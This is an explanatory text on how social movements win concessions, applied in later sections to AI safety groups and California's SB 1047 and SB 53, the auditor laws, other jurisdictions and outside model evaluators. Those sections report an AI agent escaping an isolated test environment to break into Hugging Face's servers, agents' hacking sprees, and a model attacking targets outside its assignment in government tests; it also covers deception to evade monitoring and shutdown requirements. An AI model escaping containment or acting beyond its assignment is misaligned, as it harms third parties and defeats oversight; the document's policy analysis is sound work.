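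Representation without relief is therefore not enough to show co-optation. An organization might have won a seat and stopped the police from clearing people out of the parks, even though the city opened no shelters. The four yes-or-no outcomes can combine in 16 ways. Only two of these are co-optation in Gamson's sense, where the organization wins representation but neither rights nor relief, whether or not it also gains resources for itself. Six are full response, six are preemption and two are collapse.

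Some homeless groups would object to this way of counting, because they wanted the seats for their own sake. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* lists representation on city policy committees as a goal of homeless movements and classes it as a structural gain. It again helps to ask who received the voice. Homeless people in general have gained something if the city lets shelter residents elect two members of its housing board, but if the mayor appoints the organization's president to the board, it is the organization that has gained acceptance.

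Cress and Snow wanted to know what produced each outcome. Thiem, in *Outcomes of Homeless Social Movement Organizations*, lists the six conditions they examined, each coded as present or absent:

- whether the organization was viable, meaning roughly that it lasted, met regularly and could mount a campaign;
- whether it used disruptive tactics, such as occupying empty buildings;
- whether it had sympathetic allies, chiefly on the city council;
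- whether there was city support, such as an agency responsible for homelessness;
- whether it had a clear diagnostic frame, an account of what was wrong and who was to blame;
- whether it had a clear prognostic frame, an account of what should be done.

They then used qualitative comparative analysis, the search for combinations of conditions that Amenta and Young recommend. A smaller, made-up example shows how it works. Suppose researchers study riders' associations in several cities and record whether each one is well organized (O), is disruptive (D) and has a friend on the council (F). Capital letters stand for conditions that are present and small letters for conditions that are absent. The researchers list every combination they observe and note whether the associations with that combination got a seat. They find that well-organized, disruptive associations with a friend got one (ODF),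 and so did well-organized, quiet associations with a friend (OdF). The two combinations differ only in disruption, which evidently made no difference, so the researchers can drop it:

ODF + OdF = OF

The plus sign means "or". According to the result, an association got a seat if it was well organized and had a friend on the council. If well-organized associations without a friend there got no seat, having a friend has to stay in the formula as a condition. If two associations with the same combination of conditions had different results, the researchers would go back to their notes for something they had overlooked.

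The method allows for several routes to the same outcome, which suited Cress and Snow's findings. Viable organizations with clear frames did best, but whether disruption helped depended on the political setting, and no single route led to every outcome. If occupying a building failed in one city, that probably doesn't mean it was a mistake in another.

The method is less reliable when there are many conditions and few cases. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and 15 organizations can show at most 15 of them, so at least 49 combinations are missing from the data. Any simple formula depends partly on what researchers assume about those missing combinations. Changing how one case is coded can also change the formula, as it could change the counts in Gamson's small co-optation cell.

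City support is also hard to treat as a condition, because groups can help bring it about. In 1988 Philadelphia's mayor, Wilson Goode, created an office to run the city's services for the homeless, partly in response to advocacy. If such an office gives a seat to a homeless organization whose pressure helped create the office, a researcher who codes it as background will give the organization too little credit.

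In the dataset that Thiem documents, representation is one of Cress and Snow's four outcomes and not one of their six conditions, so their analysis does not test whether a seat leads to relief. A researcher could treat representation as a condition instead, but would then have seven conditions and 128 possible combinations for the same 15 organizations. The codes also give no dates, so, like Gamson's, they don't show whether the seat or the gain came first.

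Even a simple count would not settle much with so few cases. Suppose that six of 15 riders' associations have seats, and that four of those six (67%) won back their night buses, compared with three of the nine without seats (33%). If seats made no difference, chance would still produce a result at least this favorable to the associations with seats about 23% of the time.

Another worry about seats is that groups become tame when they depend on others. In *Mobilization at the Margins*, an earlier article from the same fieldwork, Cress and Snow (1996) found that support from benefactors helped homeless organizations stay viable without moderating their tactics. This is good evidence against the idea that outside money always softens a group. But a church that lends a homeless organization a room usually wants it to succeed, while a city that pays for the room may be the target of its protests.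 We can't infer from the finding that support from an antagonist would be equally harmless.

### The nuclear freeze and hazardous waste

Thomas Rochon and Daniel Mazmanian made the best-known case for seeking a seat in policymaking in a 1993 article. They distinguished between a movement's efforts to change policy, to gain a part in the policy process, and to change the values of society at large. They argued that gaining a part in the process is the most effective way to influence policy, because authorities are often more willing to let a movement in than to accept its demands, and once inside, it can try to influence decisions directly.

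Their example of a movement that sought policy change directly was the nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to agree to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the bombers and missiles that carry them. Meyer and Rochon (1997) recount in *Coalitions and Political Movements* that the campaign mobilized huge numbers of people, organized a mass lobby in Washington, worked in elections and won some support in Congress. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the resolution was not binding, and the two governments never agreed to a freeze.

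The other example was the movement to control hazardous waste, in which environmentalists gained a part in writing and carrying out regulations. Rochon and Mazmanian argued that this let them influence policy. Suh summarizes the comparison by saying that the environmental movement gained access and achieved its goals while the antinuclear movement failed, which makes it sound as if both had tried the same thing. The freeze campaign mainly sought a change in policy, so its failure is poor evidence of what would have happened if it had asked for a seat and got one.

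It is also debatable whether the freeze failed completely. It helped to push President Reagan into arms talks, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. But the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had his own reasons to want a deal, so the campaign can claim only part of the credit. Its effect on values seems to have been shallow. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* points out that the campaign made more Americans worry about nuclear war, but that by the 1984 election the public was more concerned about the economy.

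The two movements differed in much more than access. A freeze would have required a few people in each of two rival governments to make one very large decision, largely in secret. Hazardous waste involves thousands of smaller decisions about which sites to clean up first, how clean they must be and where new waste can go. Residents who lose an argument about one site can try again at the next. A seat is probably worth much more where an agency makes many decisions that it can adjust a little at a time, even if the people in the seats are no better at persuading officials than the freeze campaigners.

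It is also hard to credit seats with the toxic-waste movement's largest gains, because some of the most important ones came before the seats. In the late 1970s, residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood in Niagara Falls, New York, discovered that a chemical company had buried some 20,000 tons of waste there. In May 1980 they held two federal environmental officials in a house for several hours and demanded that the government move them out. Two days later, although the residents had no seat, President Carter agreed to relocate families who wanted to leave. The hostage-taking was not the only pressure on him, because a government study had just reported possible chromosome damage among the residents.

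In December of that year, Congress passed the Superfund law, which let the government make companies pay to clean up old dumps. This is close to a binding constraint, since a company cannot excuse itself from paying. In 1986, Congress amended the law to strengthen the public's part in choosing cleanup plans and to offer local groups grants of up to $50,000 to hire their own technical advisers. The movement thus had a major policy before it gained much of its formal role in carrying that policy out.

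Participation may still have mattered a great deal after that. Burstein and colleagues argue that groups need different resources after a law passes, especially the legal and technical expertise to see whether anyone is enforcing it. A family living beside a dump may know that the water smells wrong but have no way to judge an engineer's claim that a clay cap will contain the waste. With an adviser and a place at the meeting, the family can question the claim while there is still time to change the plan. On the scale above, this kind of seat affects output and impact, and anyone who looked only at when Congress passed the main law would miss its value.

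Rochon and Mazmanian's central premise, that authorities grant seats more readily than policies, can also support the opposite conclusion, since seats might be easy to get because officials give up nothing by granting them. Their argument also requires that enough of the groups that get seats go on to win their policies. Suppose, hypothetically, that a group has a 10% chance of winning its policy from outside and a 60% chance of getting a seat if it tries for one instead. Trying for a seat is the better route only if more than about one in six of the groups that get one go on to win the policy (0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1). If one in four do, trying for a seat gives the group a 15% chance of winning the policy. If only one in ten do, the chance falls to 6%, and the group would do better to stay outside.

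Many groups can pursue both routes at once. But a group that must promise to stop protesting to get a seat gives up part of that 10%, and it should weigh that loss against the benefits of the seat.

### When officials choose whom to admit

Comparing groups that have seats with groups that don't may not show whether a seat helps a group win, because officials decide who gets a seat and may prefer groups whose demands are easy to meet. A city willing to extend a shelter's opening hours loses little by inviting the people who ask for longer hours. It has more reason to keep out a group that wants the city to seize vacant apartment buildings.

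In this made-up example, half of 100 groups have demands that are easy to meet and half have demands that are hard to meet. An easy demand succeeds 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not the group has a seat. Officials give seats to 40 of the groups with easy demands and ten of the groups with hard ones.

| | Cheap demands | Costly demands | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a seat | 24 of 40 win (60%) | 1 of 10 wins (10%) | 25 of 50 win (50%) |
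| Without a seat | 6 of 10 win (60%) | 4 of 40 win (10%) | 10 of 50 win (20%) |

When all demands are counted together, groups with seats succeed two and a half times as often as groups without them, even though the seats have no effect. Separating demands that require small concessions from those that require large ones shows this, but a researcher can do that only if she knows how much officials would have had to concede on each demand. Officials seldom record this, and groups with seats may have reduced their demands to be invited.

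Selection can also bias the comparison against seats. The TVA gave the farm interests influence because they were dangerous, and a government may likewise invite the groups that could do it the most harm. If those groups also want the most expensive things, many of them will fail despite having seats, and a simple comparison will make seats look less useful than they are.

Burstein and colleagues offer a theory that helps explain both patterns. They see protest as bargaining in which a group's power depends on how much the target needs something that the group, or one of its allies, can give or withhold. A group with this power might well get a seat and then a policy, and both would result from that power. The seat could still be useful as a convenient place to bargain. But a group that copied its strategy and had nothing the officials needed would get much less from the same kind of seat.

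The most convincing comparison would be between groups that want the same thing but were admitted or turned away by officials for reasons unrelated to their chances of getting it. Suppose an environmental agency can fund advisory panels at only 20 of 40 similar waste sites and chooses the 20 by lot. If residents near the sites with panels later get more thorough cleanups, the panels are very likely the reason. Agencies rarely choose by lot, but a fixed budget or an administrative boundary sometimes has nearly the same effect. For example, two neighborhoods a mile apart may have the same contamination but fall under different regional offices, one of which consults residents more than the other.

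### Telling a slow gain from co-optation

Timing is a separate problem, because a group that has gained nothing so far may be about to gain a great deal. Burstein and colleagues mention that the NAACP, the largest civil rights organization in the United States, regularly testified before congressional committees well before the civil rights movement peaked. Yet Congress passed no civil rights act between 1875 and 1957. A coder who looked only at federal legislation in 1955 would have concluded that the NAACP had years of access and no gains. Within the next ten years, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act.

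This does not prove that the testimony eventually led to those laws. By 1965 there had also been years of marches, sit-ins and boycotts. Burstein and colleagues cite Steven Barkan's study of protest campaigns in five southern cities, which found that protesters were more likely to reach their goals where white opponents responded with violence, particularly when the national press reported it, as in Birmingham and Selma. Protest was less successful where officials used legal means, such as banning demonstrations. The NAACP's long experience in Washington may have helped to turn public outrage into well-drafted laws, but the testimony had gone on for years without producing them.

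Waiting for gains is a slow way to find out whether a seat is useful. Suppose a useful seat gives a group a 10% chance of a gain each year, a useless one leaves it with the 2% chance it would have had anyway, and the two kinds of seat seem equally likely at the start. The chance of no gain in five years is about 59% with a useful seat and 90% with a useless one, so five years without a gain should raise our estimate that the seat is useless from 50% to only about 60%. The estimate rises to about 70% after ten years without a gain and 85% after twenty.

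Whether a seat leads to gains also depends on which gains are counted. Suh describes Diane Bush's argument that Western women's movements gained access to policy making and helped produce many laws on gender, but that this blunted the movements and left the underlying causes of inequality in place. Bush called this "failure through success". On Schumaker's scale, access led to policy but the impact fell short, so someone who counted only the laws would conclude that the seats had worked.

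Smaller, earlier signs can help an observer judge sooner whether a gain is coming. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) treat attention in Congress as an intermediate step that should make a movement's preferred outcome more likely but does not guarantee it. They also suspect that movements are better at winning attention than at changing policy. If they are right, a hearing is weak evidence of a coming gain, because many groups that get hearings get no further.

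Steps that commit the target's money or effort are better evidence. A homeless organization might hold two seats on a city's shelter board for three years without a single new bed. If the city has bought a site, put construction money in next year's budget and applied for permits, the beds are probably just delayed, since a city that only wanted to keep its critics busy would be unlikely to buy land. If the board has spent the three years revising a statement of principles, the organization has much more reason to worry that it has been co-opted. An explanation for the delay should also be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "the permits will take until March" rather than "these things take time."

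Land and permits show that a gain is on its way, but they don't show that the seats helped produce it, because the city might have planned the shelter before it appointed anyone. Felix Kolb complains that scholars often present correlations between a movement's activity and an outcome without explaining how one led to the other. The board's papers can help supply that explanation. Suppose the first draft of the plan put the shelter beside a highway, the homeless members objected that nobody could reach it without a car, and the next draft moved it near a bus station. That is good evidence that the homeless members changed the plan, especially if the new site was more expensive and no one else on the board had asked for it.

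It also helps to look at what the organization could still do if the city stopped listening. A group that has kept its members and is still willing to occupy a building can respond if the city cuts the promised shelter from its budget. A group with the same two seats and the same promise, but which disbanded its membership three years ago, would get the same codes today and be far more likely to end up with nothing.

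## Frontier AI laws compared with what safety groups asked for

Successive drafts of a plan can show what a challenger won and lost. For AI safety groups, which want to prevent advanced AI from killing large numbers of people or escaping human control, the best set of drafts comes from California. In 2024 some of these groups sponsored a state bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers take reasonable care to prevent such disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder bill, SB 53.

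### What the sponsors asked for in 2024

In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside organization that proposes it and usually helps write it, while the legislator who introduces it is its author. Senator Scott Wiener authored both bills. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth-led group; and Economic Security California Action, which mainly campaigns on economic policy. The bill's text is the best written record of what they wanted from the state.

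The final text of SB 1047 is an imperfect record of what the groups asked for, because the sponsors made concessions before it passed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes an early version that would have created a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In August 2024, after objections from Anthropic and other companies, Wiener dropped the new agency and limited the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Comparing SB 53 with the final text of SB 1047 therefore somewhat underestimates how far the groups retreated.

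Even so, the final text was demanding. According to the copy in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, at a cost of over $100 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down promptly. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

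A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could consider how good its safety plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar developers' plans. A developer could not have met this duty by setting low standards and keeping to them.

The bill also provided for a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved the state's regulations and guidance and had to include an expert in AI safety. This would not quite have been inclusion in Gamson's sense, because the bill barred members from taking instructions from anyone, so the expert could not have served as the sponsors' delegate.

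The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Assembly passed it that August. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. According to the summary in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. That reason does not fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, because SB 53 also covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how they are used. The two bills differ mainly in how much they require of developers.

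### From the expert group to SB 53

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of a foreign policy institute, to lead his expert group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. None of the bill's sponsors was among the leaders, though they could submit written comments on the draft report, as could anyone else. The final report of June 2025 favored transparency, independent evaluation, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system.

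Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January as a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. After the report came out, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) says the final law adopts key elements of the experts' report. A summer version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September.

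The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, lists its sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, a newer nonprofit. Two of the three had also sponsored SB 1047. Safety groups had a formal role in writing both bills but did not lead the group whose advice shaped the second.

Amenta and his colleagues divide lawmaking into four stages, and the groups' claim to influence is strongest at the agenda stage. Newsom set up the expert group when he vetoed their bill, SB 1047, so without the bill there would probably have been no report for SB 53 to follow. The groups' influence on SB 53's content is harder to establish, since the experts had recommended most of it. SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 pass by making it look modest by comparison, as the Townsend Plan may have done for Social Security.

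Sponsoring a bill is also weak evidence of acceptance. If the antagonist is the AI companies, it is no evidence, because the invitation came from a sympathetic legislator. If the antagonist is the state government, the sponsors had an ally in the Senate but no comparable position with the governor, who had the veto. Any gains they made in 2025 therefore did not come from a formal role in government or the companies.

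### The two texts side by side

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with SB 53, the law Newsom signed. GovBuddy's *SB 53* contains the law's full text. Most of the SB 53 duties below apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Developer must be able to stop training and every copy it controls | None | Dropped |
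| Duty to prevent harm | Take reasonable care; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None beyond following one's own safety plan | Dropped |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026, with a redacted report made public | Describe the approach to outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved | Dropped |
| Published safety plan | Must contain protections that would meet the duty of care | Must cover ten topics, but the developer sets the standards | Weakened |
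| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including incidents that only raise the risk of critical harm | Usually within 15 days, and mostly for incidents that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage | Weakened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, and contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, where there is harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm | Mostly weakened |
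| Oversight board | Nine members, including an AI safety expert | None | Dropped |
| Public computing cluster | A plan for one, if the state funds it | A plan for one, if the state funds it | Kept |

The computing cluster was the only provision that survived largely intact. It would give researchers and small companies access to computing power, which at least one sponsor wanted for its own sake, but it would do nothing to restrain developers.

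The penalties are hard to compare by size alone because they apply to different failures. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million in computation could have been fined up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for failing to publish a document, even if nobody is hurt. Its fines are smaller but cover a wider range of failures, and it does not expressly allow the attorney general to seek a court order against a developer, as SB 1047 would have.

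In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter with a second set of demands, on whistleblowing. The Assembly committee quoted it at the start of its analysis of SB 1047. The employees wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection if they went public after other routes had failed. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and protects covered employees who go to the attorney general or a federal authority. It does not specifically protect an employee who goes to a newspaper, and an engineer whose job does not involve critical incidents must rely on California's older whistleblower law.

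### First constraint or codified practice?

SB 53's own findings support the view that it codified what companies already did. The legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing safety frameworks, the law's term for safety plans. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each described dangerous capabilities the company would test for and safeguards it would apply if it found them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed and said the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and other developers already followed.

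These developers did have to change some things. They had usually published safety reports with new models, but sometimes late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. SB 53 requires the report by the day of release. Large developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, which outsiders would otherwise seldom hear about. It is also now illegal for a developer to break its own framework, which in 2024 risked little more than bad publicity.

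That last change is the best argument for calling SB 53 a first constraint, but a developer can rewrite its framework. It has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to allow it to relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. SB 53 would still allow that revision today. A framework is therefore like the transit board's resolution to run night buses, which the board could repeal at its next meeting. It is stronger than that resolution in one respect, because a developer that breaks its framework cannot excuse the breach by rewriting the framework later.

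Breaches are also hard to detect because, with no auditor, the attorney general must learn of them from a whistleblower, a journalist or the developer. The developer also has little to fear from a single fine. For a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours' revenue. If finishing a safety test its framework requires would delay a release and cost the company $20 million, and it thinks the state has a 50% chance of finding out if it skips the test, the expected fine is only $500,000. The company might still run the test for fear of a scandal or a lawsuit from its customers, but it had those reasons before SB 53.

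Both readings are partly right. The duties to publish, report incidents and avoid misleading statements meet most of the test for a binding constraint, since a developer cannot waive them and the state can penalize a breach. But developers still largely decide for themselves what to do to make a model safe. The law probably matters most for companies that published least before it passed, because they must now write down standards that a court can hold them to.

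### The Hugging Face attack and the first lawsuit

A break-in in the summer of 2026 showed how much the narrower definition of a reportable incident could matter. On July 21, OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

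SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack is not publicly known to have caused any. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to provoke such behavior. Lawyers could dispute whether the escape qualified. SB 1047 would have left less room for dispute because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If the escape met that definition, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report it to the attorney general.

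Nobody outside the government can yet check how well companies have complied with the reporting duty. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is not due until January 2027.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. He sued the company on November 16. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* lists the grounds as public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

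The Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over business practices that break other laws, so SB 53 could still figure in the case. But if the court orders changes because OpenAI created a public nuisance, California could have imposed that binding constraint without any frontier AI law. The suit also bears on detection. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and of withholding the full list of incidents it knows about. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, SB 53's reports had not fully informed the state about what was happening inside the company.

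### The auditor laws and the return of dropped demands

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, which SB 53 had largely left out. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and, from January 2029, bars anyone not on it from auditing compliance with California law. It also forbids auditors to assess their own earlier work or a company in which they have a financial interest. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, state-approved status as "independent verification organizations".

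Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The binding duties in both laws fall on the auditors. A company that chooses an audit under SB 813 may get some help in court if someone sues over harm from its model, because the audit is relevant, though not conclusive.

Safety groups again had a formal role. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as SB 813's sponsor and records support from AI safety organizations and opposition from technology trade associations. But OpenAI supported both bills, perhaps because it expected them to burden it little or because it wanted the legal benefit of an audit. Either way, it is hard to count the two laws as concessions that challengers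 forced from the company.

They may still become useful, because a state that later requires audits will need qualified auditors and rules on conflicts of interest. On September 18, Newsom ordered officials to speed up both laws, with criteria for the verification organizations due by May 2027 and the register by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. He also asked for advice on an emergency shutdown mechanism, auditors based inside AI companies and wider incident reporting.

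The advice came out on November 18 from a new panel of four experts. Its members include Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who studies the governance of technology. Much of what the panel proposed had been in SB 1047. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the panel wants independent auditors to test models, developers to prove they can shut models down, companies to report incidents within 48 hours, and whistleblower protection to cover contractors and former employees.

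In some respects the panel went further than SB 1047, the vetoed bill. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, whereas the panel would let state officials order a shutdown if a company refused to act. The panel also suggested that the state, instead of the companies, might assign auditors to evaluations, and that the government should be able to limit the use of AI to design AI.

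These are recommendations, and legislators could not introduce bills based on them until December 7. If they become law, safety groups can reasonably claim to have written down the main ideas two years earlier. But the same governor rejected a shutdown requirement in 2024, when the groups were already asking for it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm and describes his order as a response to attacks by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic. This resembles Goldstone's account of the 53 groups, in which a crisis helps whichever challengers happen to be active at the time. The groups' preparation could still have mattered, since an alarmed governor can act faster when someone has already drafted a bill.

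### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act followed a similar course. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes that brought it closer to SB 53 and removed the ban. The final law is somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, so it is not yet known how New York will enforce it.

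Illinois went further than California on audits. Its July 2026 law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. California's sponsors had sought such audits but lost them in the 2024 veto and again in the September 2025 amendments. An outside auditor could greatly improve detection, the weakest part of SB 53. How much the audits constrain developers will depend on what auditors are allowed to see and what happens to a company that fails.

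In the European Union, researchers had a more direct part in writing the rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and providers can use a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to chair the groups working on the code. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has repeatedly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The chairs drafted the text and revised it after comments from companies, governments and civil society groups.

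The chairs served as individual experts, and no safety group had sent them. A strict coder would therefore record that the Commission included people who shared some of the groups' concerns, not the groups themselves. This distinction matters less for judging the result. The code's safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions, and for reports of serious incidents within days.

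Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. The duties in the AI Act apply to Meta anyway, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million, several hundred times the most that California could recover for one violation of SB 53. On paper, the EU rules come closer than SB 53 to a binding constraint on how companies develop AI, but after only a few months of enforcement it is too early to tell whether the Commission will use its strongest powers.

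### Federal attempts to override state law

The federal government could undo much of what the groups won in the states. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. The Governor of California, in *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), listed the state's frontier AI rules among the protections at risk.

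An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting federal override would need an act of Congress or a court ruling. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for an override in a policy framework that Tech Jack Solutions describes as recommending federal authority over state AI regulation. When Newsom released his experts' recommendations that November, he still justified new state laws by pointing to the lack of federal ones.

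SB 53 allows for federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, provided it is at least as strict. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. It overrides any rules on catastrophic AI risk that California cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, so safety groups cannot seek a stricter ordinance in San Francisco, where several of the main developers are based.

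A developer cannot waive SB 53 on its own, but it can ask Congress to replace it. When OpenAI announced its support for California's auditor laws in September 2026, it also urged Congress to adopt national safety requirements based on what models can do. Such requirements could be much stronger than SB 53, especially if they included audits or a duty of care. Or they could repeat SB 53's duties to publish and report while preventing California from adding the shutdown powers its experts have just recommended.

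## Outside evaluators and government AI institutes

OpenAI invited a few outside evaluators to its offices, where they read internal records similar to those California's attorney general had to subpoena. These evaluators are closer to the leading AI developers' decisions than any other outsiders. But the developers choose whom to invite, and no arrangement known by December 2026 lets an evaluator delay a release.

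### Access by invitation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI models can do and reviews how developers manage the risks. It grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a safety research group, and became independent in 2023. Its first work with developers was informal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement on METR's website that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given METR some non-public access and free computing credits for pilot tests, and that METR wanted formal arrangements and firm commitments on access.

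By 2025 OpenAI was routinely using outside testers. In its questionnaire answers, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company named METR, two other private groups, and the American and British government institutes. It said that testers of its o3 model received early versions as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. The company still decides which model they see, when, and for how long.

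A test that ends just before a launch leaves little time to act on the results. METR published the summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, the day Anthropic released the model. Anthropic could have used the results before then, but people who relied on the public summary got it too late to ask for a delay.

METR gets to see more when it reviews a company's reasoning. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models, and METR checks parts of them. For a pilot review in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 report, it received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A reviewer who has read the cut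 passages can tell the public whether they weaken the report's argument.

METR does not take payment from companies for these assessments. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months, so it hardly needs their fees. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that METR receives computing credits from the companies it works with. Donors could replace those credits, but METR would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models.

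The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are publicly funded government bodies. Both began as "AI Safety Institutes" and took their present names in 2025. Neither can compel a developer to hand over a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. In May 2026 CAISI announced expanded testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI. Hatheway adds that CAISI concentrates on national security risks and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government, which is not how an overseer would usually describe itself. The White House was then considering a plan for officials to examine new models first, but that review would not necessarily have blocked a release.

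Government testers sometimes get results. In 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day. The fix protected users, but it also protected OpenAI's product and required little sacrifice, so it is poor evidence of what the company would do if acting on a finding could delay a launch.

The British institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute reported this on September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3. The company may have known the result sooner,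 and the public version has the safeguards. Still, outsiders learned of the problem too late to argue about the launch.

### Whom an evaluator represents

Consultation is the easiest of Gamson's four signs of acceptance to find here. Developers ask METR for its views and give it evidence to inform them. They also negotiate with METR over what its staff may see and publish, but not over how to build or release a model. They formally recognize it as a competent evaluator, but not as the spokesman for any constituency. In Offe's terms, METR has had procedural success without much political success.

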